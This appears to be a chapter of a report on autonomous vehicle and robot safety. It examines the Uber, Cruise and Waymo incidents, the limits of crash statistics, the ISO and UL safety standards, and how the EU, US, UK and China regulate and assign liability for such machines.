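Human drivers break this rule too, as the drivers of the other five cars did in Austin. Their mistakes vary from driver to driver, but the cars in a fleet run much the same software, so a fault can recur wherever the same situation comes up until the company fixes it. Shared software also allowed Waymo to update more than 3,000 cars in 12 days.

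The rarer an outcome is, the more driving it takes to measure its rate. The US has about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower than that. Miles driven with older software are only partial evidence about the current version, because a new release can introduce a fault, as the August 2025 release did.

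A low crash rate also doesn't show whether a car took enough care on a particular street. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, during the morning drop-off. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked car and, according to Waymo, had minor injuries. NHTSA opened an investigation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), into whether the car should have been driving more cautiously with so many children nearby. Comparing the car with average human drivers can't settle this, because the average includes people who drive too fast past schools.

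### Uber in 2018: a delay to prevent false alarms

Accident investigations give details that fleet statistics lack. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software, with a human operator behind the wheel. The NTSB used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in its final report, published in 2019.

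| Seconds before impact | What the software had concluded | What the car did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Radar had detected an object, classified as a vehicle | Continued at about 44 mph |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switched between "vehicle" and "other" | Continued |
| 2.6 | The object was a bicycle | Continued |
| 1.5 | An unknown object was partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around it |
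| 1.2 | A bicycle was in the car's path, and steering around it was impossible | Began a one-second delay before any braking |
| 0.2 | A collision was unavoidable | Sounded an alert and began to slow down gently |
| 0 | | Hit Herzberg at about 39 mph |

Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard or swerve for no reason, so after detecting an emergency the software held back its response for one second, a delay Uber called "action suppression". A car at 43 mph travels about 19 metres in that time. During the delay, the software could verify the hazard and work out another path, or the operator could take over, but the software alerted the operator only after the delay had ended.

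The delay was not the only cause of the crash. When the delay began, Herzberg was about 22 metres away, and the car would have needed about 26 metres to stop if it braked at 7 m/s². Had it braked immediately at that rate, it would still have hit her, but at roughly 16 mph instead of 39, and she would have been much more likely to survive.

The software had already lost more time before that. At 44 mph, the same braking needs about 28 metres, and Herzberg was more than 100 metres away when the radar detected her. The software didn't brake in time because it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It discarded an object's earlier movements whenever it reclassified the object, and it wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. A safety filter that relied on those predictions would have had nothing to correct until the last second and a half.

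Other protections failed too. The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking was switched off while Uber's software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, it prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations. The operator was watching a video on a phone and looked up about a second before the impact. Uber had earlier reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators among the contributing factors, and attributed both to a weak safety culture. Uber later removed the delay and left Volvo's emergency braking on.

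The earlier calculation for failure detectors implies that many false alarms are acceptable if they prevent a death. Uber instead suppressed false alarms and relied on the operator to stay attentive, but did too little to ensure that the operator did.

### Cruise in 2023: pulling over with a person under the car

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran a taxi service in San Francisco with no human operator in the cars. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her at about 19 mph, ran over her and stopped.

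The car then started moving again. The software had classified the collision as a side impact, and it responded to side impacts by pulling over out of traffic. The car travelled about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to roughly 7 mph, dragging the woman underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the accident for an inquiry that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Exponent found that the software had lost track of the pedestrian, although her legs were visible to one of the car's cameras. It concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

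Pulling over is often the right way to reach a minimal risk condition, but here the software treated it as safe without knowing where the pedestrian had gone. When a person has just disappeared from view beside the car, staying put may block a lane, but moving can cause an irreversible injury. The car needed a rule for that uncertainty as well as one for side impacts. Remote staff could hardly have made the decision in time, because the car moved for only a few seconds.

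California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In November Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how they respond after a collision.

The case also shows that a fleet's public record is only as complete as the reports its operator files, unless someone else has a camera at the scene, as Austin's school buses did. Cruise's initial crash report to NHTSA left out the dragging. Its staff showed regulators a video, but relied on the recording to convey what had happened instead of describing it.

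Neither accident shows how often the software makes such mistakes. Investigators examined these two cars because someone had been badly hurt, and nobody examined the trips when the same software made the same mistake on an empty road. The Uber report can establish that the delay made this collision worse, but not how many needless emergency stops the delay had prevented. Both reports are most useful as sources of test cases. An engineer can check how any new system responds when an object's classification changes or a person beside the car disappears from view.

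### Injuries from industrial and humanoid robots

Accidents involving robots outside traffic are much less well documented. In a 2023 study, Larry Layne found 41 US workplace deaths from 1992 to 2017 that involved robots. Of these, 83% involved stationary robots, and in 78% a robot moving under its own power struck the worker, often during maintenance. Urada, the Kawasaki worker killed in 1981, died in similar circumstances.

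Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024) found 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022 in the severe injury reports that employers send to the US workplace safety regulator. Stationary robots caused 66 injuries, mainly amputated fingers and fractures of the head and torso, while mobile robots caused 27, mainly broken legs and feet. The reports cover only injuries that led to a hospital stay, an amputation or the loss of an eye, and only in states where the federal regulator is in charge. The study cannot give an injury rate, because nobody records how many hours people spend near robots.

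These deaths and injuries also provide little evidence about AI agents, because all the deaths in Layne's study came before anyone used a language model to plan a robot's work. They do show that robots have most often killed people during maintenance. Fences and scanners protect people during normal production, but a maintenance worker has to enter the protected area and may need to keep the power on while looking for a fault. A laboratory that tests its robot's rules only on errands would miss this situation.

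In November 2023, an industrial robot that lifted boxes of peppers in South Korea crushed a man to death while he was checking its sensor. According to press reports, the robot had failed to distinguish him from a box, so this case is closer to the perception problems described earlier.

Evidence on humanoids consists largely of videos and allegations. In a lawsuit filed in November 2025, a former head of product safety at Figure AI, a humanoid developer, alleged that the company's robots could move with enough force to fracture a human skull. The complaint also alleges that a malfunctioning robot cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure disputes the allegations. Even if true, they concern what a robot could do to someone. There is no public count of the hours humanoids have spent within reach of people, so few or no reported injuries could mean either that the machines are safe or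 that they have mostly worked away from people.

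## Law and standards: what must be shown, and who answers for harm

A company selling a new robot has no accident record, so it must show by other means that the machine is safe enough. How much it must show depends on the country and the kind of machine. Anyone selling a robot arm in Europe must first show that it meets a long list of safety requirements. In the United States, no federal agency approves driving software before it goes on the road, although some states require a permit.

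### Risk assessment and reliability ratings

Proof usually starts with a risk assessment. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), sets out the steps. The maker defines the machine's intended use and foreseeable misuse, lists the hazards, estimates how likely and how severe each injury is, and decides which risks to reduce. The maker must remove hazards where it can, then add protection against those that remain, and only then rely on warnings. For the laboratory's robot, unbreakable bottles come first, then a spill sensor, then a sign telling chemists to wear goggles.

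A protection that depends on electronics also needs a reliability rating. The common scale runs from performance level (PL) a, the lowest, to PL e. ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, assigns a default level to each safety function. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, written by a member of the standards committee, gives these examples from the 2025 edition:

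| Safety function | What it does | Default rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency stop | Stops all hazardous functions when someone presses a button | PL c |
| Protective stop | Stops hazardous functions when a device such as a scanner triggers it | PL d |
| Reduced speed | Holds the robot to a set speed of at most 250 mm/s | PL d |

The emergency stop has the lowest rating of the three. The Machinery Regulation treats it as a backup for other protections, not a substitute.

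KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, an interview published by a maker of robot controls, reports that one way of meeting the standard requires fewer than 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. At that rate, one robot running continuously would have a dangerous failure about every 258 years, and a fleet of 1,000 would have one about every three months. Engineers calculate the rate, rather than waiting for failures, using failure data for the parts and the design of the circuit, such as whether a second channel still stops the robot when the first one breaks.

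### Industrial, service and balancing robots

The previous edition of ISO 10218, from 2011, required PL d for nearly all safety functions. According to IBF Solutions, designers may now depart from the default ratings if they carry out a fuller risk assessment, and very weak robots can usually meet a lower level, PL b. For robots that work without a fence, the standard limits the pressure and force of contact with a person. It distinguishes between trapping a person's hand against a table and merely pushing their arm aside. It also requires a normal stop for everyday use, which should not make the robot drop its load.

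The standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) excludes household products and service robots that the public can reach. Service robots come under ISO 13482, whose current edition dates from 2014. ISO lists the replacement as a final draft in the approval phase. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), a summary of a guide for industrial buyers, reports that it was still unpublished in September. BSI's *BS EN IEC 63682 Robots for household and similar use* (2026), a draft standard for household robots, went out for comment in January.

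Robots that must balance are the hardest to fit into safety rules, because machine safety has traditionally relied on cutting the power. Under the Machinery Regulation, a machine's motors normally lose power once it has stopped. If the machine has to stay powered, its control system must monitor and maintain the stop. A standing humanoid needs power to balance, so it requires this monitored stop, the category 2 stop described earlier.

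ISO 25785-1 is meant to cover such robots, whether they have legs or wheels. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, a supplier in the working group, dates the project's start to July 2025 and gives a three-year timeline, which would put publication around mid-2028. ISO lists the standard as a committee draft, an early stage when members still comment on the text. The draft covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It also excludes the hazards of handling dangerous loads, naming acids and bases as examples, so a humanoid carrying the laboratory's acid would need a separate analysis even after the standard is published.

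Industry plays a large part in writing these documents. Machine Design reports that the expert group for ISO 10218 has 160 members, most of them from industry. The industry members know the machines well, but they also have an interest in requirements their employers can meet.

### Why learned behaviour fits the ratings badly

A reliability rating describes how often a protection stops working because something in it breaks, but a neural network can miss a person even when nothing is broken. Suppose the laboratory's robot meets ten people an hour and its network misses one in 1,000. It then misses someone about every 100 hours, which is more than 20,000 times the limit of 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Even if only one miss in 1,000 led to contact, contacts would still occur at more than 20 times the limit.

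A better network would narrow the gap, but its maker would have trouble proving it. If the maker relied on testing alone, it would need about 6.8 million hours without a dangerous failure, or some 770 years on one robot, to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below the limit. Duplicating the detector, the usual remedy for unreliable parts, does little here, because a second copy of the network will miss whatever the first misses, such as a person in a white coat against a white wall. The car industry has a separate standard, ISO 21448 (2022), for hazards that arise without any fault, but it gives no formula for converting a network's test score into a performance level.

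The practical answer is to keep learned components out of the safety function. A scanner and a simple circuit can meet the safety rating and stop the robot whatever the network outputs, much like the simple controller in the Simplex architecture. This works for collisions, but no rated sensor can detect that the robot is about to pour bleach into acid.

Risk assessment is similarly difficult. The maker of a metal press can list what it will do, but the maker of an agent that accepts spoken requests cannot, and a new language model can change how the agent interprets the same request. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, a presentation from the standards body ASTM, Prather argues that existing standards were designed for "static, isolated machines" and overlook balance and untrained users. Research has done little to address this. Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies in *Safety Engineering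 for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with standards.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It suits learned systems better than a checklist does, because the developer has to explain why the evidence is enough. UL 4600, a voluntary American standard first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should contain but does not prescribe a technology or a passing score.

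The top claim for the laboratory might be that the robot will not hit anyone at more than a walking pace. Three claims could support it:

- The scanner detects a person soon enough, as tests with people in different clothes and positions show.
- The robot brakes at 0.5 m/s² or better, as measurements on the laboratory's floor show.
- No command can reach the motors without passing the speed limit, as an inspection of every channel shows.

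A reviewer then looks for ways each claim could be false. A puddle of solvent would make the second claim false, so the laboratory has to add wet-floor tests, slow the robot down or keep the floor dry. UL 4600 also calls for developers to choose indicators that reveal in use when an assumption has failed, even if nobody is hurt. A driverless car passing a stopped school bus would be such an indicator, because it contradicts the claim that the car obeys school-bus signals, whatever the crash rate.

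The main objection to safety cases is that developers write the argument themselves and may set out to confirm what they already believe. A British Nimrod aircraft had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people preparing the case had already assumed the aircraft was safe and had missed the hazard that destroyed it. UL 4600 calls for independent assessment, which helps only if the assessor is free to reject the case.

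### The EU's Machinery Regulation

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. It excludes cars, which have their own approval rules, and machines "specially designed and constructed for research purposes for temporary use in laboratories". It might therefore not cover a prototype built for one chemistry project, but it would cover a commercial robot that a laboratory bought for daily errands.

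Several of the European Union's requirements concern machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The risk assessment must cover hazards from any changes in behaviour that the maker intended and could foresee. The control system must keep the machine within its "defined task and movement space", and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules, even during learning, if the change could create a hazard. The solvent robot could therefore learn a faster route but could not lawfully learn to ignore its speed limit near people.

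The Regulation does not define "self-evolving". Cristal Standards (2025), in a company blog post, describes considerable debate over the term among lawyers and AI practitioners. The term plainly covers a robot that keeps learning after sale. It is less clear whether it also covers a network that the maker trained once and then froze, and many robots use such networks.

Whether a learned component ensures a safety function affects who checks the machine. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories that need assessment by an outside body, and two of them concern self-evolving systems that use machine learning to ensure a safety function. A learned person detector that triggers the protective stop could belong there. A language model that plans the robot's task probably would not, because its purpose is to get the work done. For most other robots, the maker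 checks compliance itself. These rules give makers a reason to build the protection from conventional parts, which is probably good for safety, but they leave the planner without an outside check even though it may endanger people.

The Regulation also requires software-based safety systems in self-evolving machines to record data on their safety-related decisions, which must remain available for a year. A log of safety software versions must go back five years. Both records are kept solely so that a national authority can check compliance, so they are of limited use to an injured person.

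Makers often show compliance by following a harmonised standard, one that the EU has cited in its Official Journal. Authorities then presume that the product meets the requirements the standard covers. The EU cited ISO 10218 on 7 September 2026, but under the old directive, which expires four and a half months later. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises makers to assess risks even where no harmonised standard exists yet, and to take account of the current state of science and technology to avoid liability.

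### How it fits with the AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies some AI systems as high-risk, including certain safety components of machines. Their makers would have had to satisfy both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, removed most of this overlap, and only a few articles of the AI Act now apply to machinery. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, covering matters such as risk management, human oversight, logs and the reporting of serious incidents. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028, when the AI Act's own rules for high-risk products take effect.

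For up to 18 months after January 2027, a robot will have to meet the general machine requirements but not the AI-specific ones. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French body that deals with workplace risks, points out that the real level of protection will depend on what the Commission writes.

The amendment also redefined "safety component" in the AI Act as a component whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks, or whose failure endangers people or property. According to the preamble, a system intended only for convenience or better performance has no safety function. The solvent robot's planner arguably qualifies under the second half of the definition, because a failure that sends acid into a beaker of bleach would endanger people, even if the maker describes the planner as intended only for convenience or performance.

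### China's proposals

China is preparing binding standards specifically for humanoid robots. On 2 December 2026, its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology proposed a mandatory national standard on ethical design, along with eight others. The ministry is still consulting on plans to draw up all nine, with comments open from 3 to 9 December, according to a Xinhua state news agency report carried in Legal Daily's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*.

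The ethics standard would require a humanoid to indicate continuously that it is a robot, to get the user's confirmation before intimate physical contact, and to have a single control that switches off its emotional mode. Each robot would carry a unique, unalterable code, which is meant to let investigators trace an incident to whoever is responsible (Stan, 2026, *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions*). The robot makers UBTech, Unitree and Agibot are helping to draft the ethics standard. Two of the other eight standards would deal with electrical and mechanical hazards. The remaining six cover chargers, electromagnetic interference, encryption, protection of sensitive personal data, data recording, and management of the robot as a whole.

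Some of these aims conflict. The proposal would require robots to delete stored data within set periods and destroy it permanently when they are scrapped. An investigator could use an identity code to find out which robot was involved, but not what its software had detected. The data-recording standard will have to specify which data must be preserved after an accident and for how long.

Two other Chinese documents are broader but weaker. Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026) describes guidelines that the science ministry issued on 30 November. They call for mechanisms that let people suspend, adjust or terminate a robot's operation. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) covers an August draft that aims for at least 100 standards by 2028. The ministry says more than 400 humanoid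 models have already been developed in China, so many products will be on sale before the standards are finished.

### Oversight after sale in the US and the UK

American carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, and regulators then rely on reports. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, and a 2025 amendment gives them five days to report the most serious ones. A company that identifies a safety defect must notify the agency within five working days and fix the vehicles free of charge, as Waymo did over its school-bus violations. The reporting order covers only crashes, so it would not have covered any school-bus violation in which nobody was hit.

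Other robots have no comparable system. American employers must report a worker's death within eight hours and a severe injury within 24. Companies that sell consumer products must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of learning of a defect that could create a substantial hazard. None of these rules requires companies to report near misses.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for approval before use and supervision afterwards. A vehicle must be able to drive itself "safely", meaning to an acceptable standard of safety, and "legally", meaning with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. A fleet with few crashes could therefore still fail for breaking traffic rules, such as those on school buses or their British equivalent. The government must set safety principles aimed at making these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers,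 a higher standard than the average driver.

A company called the authorised self-driving entity answers for how the vehicle drives and must make sure the vehicle still passes the test after each update. Regulators can fine the company, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Inspectors can investigate incidents to learn lessons without assigning blame. The Act became law in May 2024, but the government plans to implement it fully only in the second half of 2027.

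### What a recorder can prove

Investigators need data from before the accident. Most new cars have an event data recorder, which stores speed, braking and similar data around a crash. A US rule from 2024 lengthens the required recording from 5 seconds before the crash to 20. Twenty seconds would have covered the whole approach in the Uber accident, but the recorder would have shown only that the car did not brake. The NTSB could explain the failure to brake because Uber's software had logged how it classified Elaine Herzberg at each moment.

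United Nations rules for automated lane keeping require a different recorder, which logs when the system was switched on and when it signalled the driver to take over. This helps to settle who was driving, but does not show what the software perceived. For a robot, the most useful record would be the governance layer's audit log with sensor readings added, stored where the agent cannot edit it.

### Who pays

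The EU's revised product liability directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, makes a manufacturer liable for harm from a defective product even if nobody was careless. It covers products sold after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Software now counts as a product. A court judging whether a robot was defective must consider the effect of the robot's ability to keep learning, so the maker cannot escape liability just because the robot taught itself the dangerous behaviour. The maker also remains liable for defects that its updates introduce, and for failing to supply updates needed for safety.

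Most injured people could not prove a defect inside a neural network. Courts can therefore order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the maker refuses or if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that harm. They can also presume a defect when one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

If the solvent robot drops a bottle and blinds a chemist, the chemist could claim compensation under the directive. The laboratory could not claim under it for a ruined experiment, because only individuals can claim and property used solely for work is excluded. The robot's decision data may be gone by the time a claimant sues, because claimants generally have three years to sue and the Machinery Regulation requires the data to be kept for only one. A maker that wants to defend itself, or a laboratory that wants to support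 an injured employee, has reason to keep the data longer.

Responsibility becomes harder to assign when the laboratory replaces the planner with a newer language model. Under the Machinery Regulation, a business that makes a "substantial modification" takes on the manufacturer's duties. The manufacturer must not have planned the change, and the change must create a new hazard or increase a risk. It must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong. A new planner that is more willing to mix chemicals creates a hazard but may require neither, so it might not meet the regulation's definition.

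### Four questions compared

| | EU, machinery | US, driverless cars | UK, automated vehicles | China, humanoids (partly proposed) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who writes the rules? | Lawmakers set requirements, standards bodies add detail, and the maker defines the robot's tasks | States write traffic law, and the company turns it into software | Government sets safety principles, and the authorised company turns them and traffic law into software | Ministries, with robot makers helping to draft |
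| Who may change them by update? | The maker; anyone else who makes a substantial modification takes on the maker's duties | The company, without prior federal approval | The authorised company, if the vehicle still passes the test | No update rule among the announced contents |
| Who may override the robot? | Operators, through stop controls that must always work | The company's staff; police and emergency officials can direct it | A person in the vehicle or a licensed operator | People generally, under the November guidelines; users could switch off the emotional mode |
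| Who pays for harm? | The maker, without proof of carelessness | Whoever is liable under state law, often through insurance | The insurer first, which can then recover from the maker | Whoever is liable under existing law; codes would help to identify them |

In all four, companies make most of the detailed choices. No regulator had told Waymo whether staying behind a school bus should rank above clearing the way for another vehicle, so the company decided itself. Censi and colleagues suggested that regulations should set such priorities, but this remains largely untried.

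### Proof before sale or correction afterwards

The main argument for strict rules before sale is that some harm cannot be undone. Compensation would not restore a chemist's sight, for example. The Machinery Regulation reflects this concern in one provision, which requires the Commission to weigh how reversible the possible injuries are when it considers adding a type of machine to the lists that call for special assessment procedures. Shared software strengthens the argument, because a fault in it affects the whole fleet at once. If 10,000 robots each ran 20 errands a day and one errand in a million caused a serious injury, there would be a serious injury about every five days. If the company took a month to find and fix the fault, about six people would be injured.

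But tests before sale would probably not have found that fault, since ruling it out would take about three million errands without an injury. Waiting for complete standards also has drawbacks. If balancing robots would spare people dangerous work, mid-2028 is a long time to keep them out of factories, and delaying driverless cars that crash less than people do could lead to more deaths. Peggy Johnson, who heads the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, has called for voluntary, industry-led standards instead of binding rules, according to Le Fil Robotique. Her company would benefit from lighter regulation, which doesn't make her argument wrong but is a reason to ask for evidence that voluntary standards work.

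Releasing robots in stages avoids some of the conflict. With 100 robots instead of 10,000, the same fault would injure someone about every 500 days, and the company would have time to learn from near misses before expanding. This works only if the company has to report near misses and someone outside it can stop the expansion.

Updates need similar treatment. If Waymo had needed outside approval for every release, a reviewer might have caught the August 2025 fault, but the fix would have taken longer to reach the cars. A regulator could let companies immediately install updates that only restrict what a robot may do, and require tests against past incidents before any update that adds tasks, raises speeds or changes the ranking of rules. Even a restriction can be dangerous, since a car forbidden to cross a lane line may be unable to avoid someone lying in the road. Restrictive updates would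 therefore still need to pass a short set of tests, including some where the robot has to move to keep people safe.
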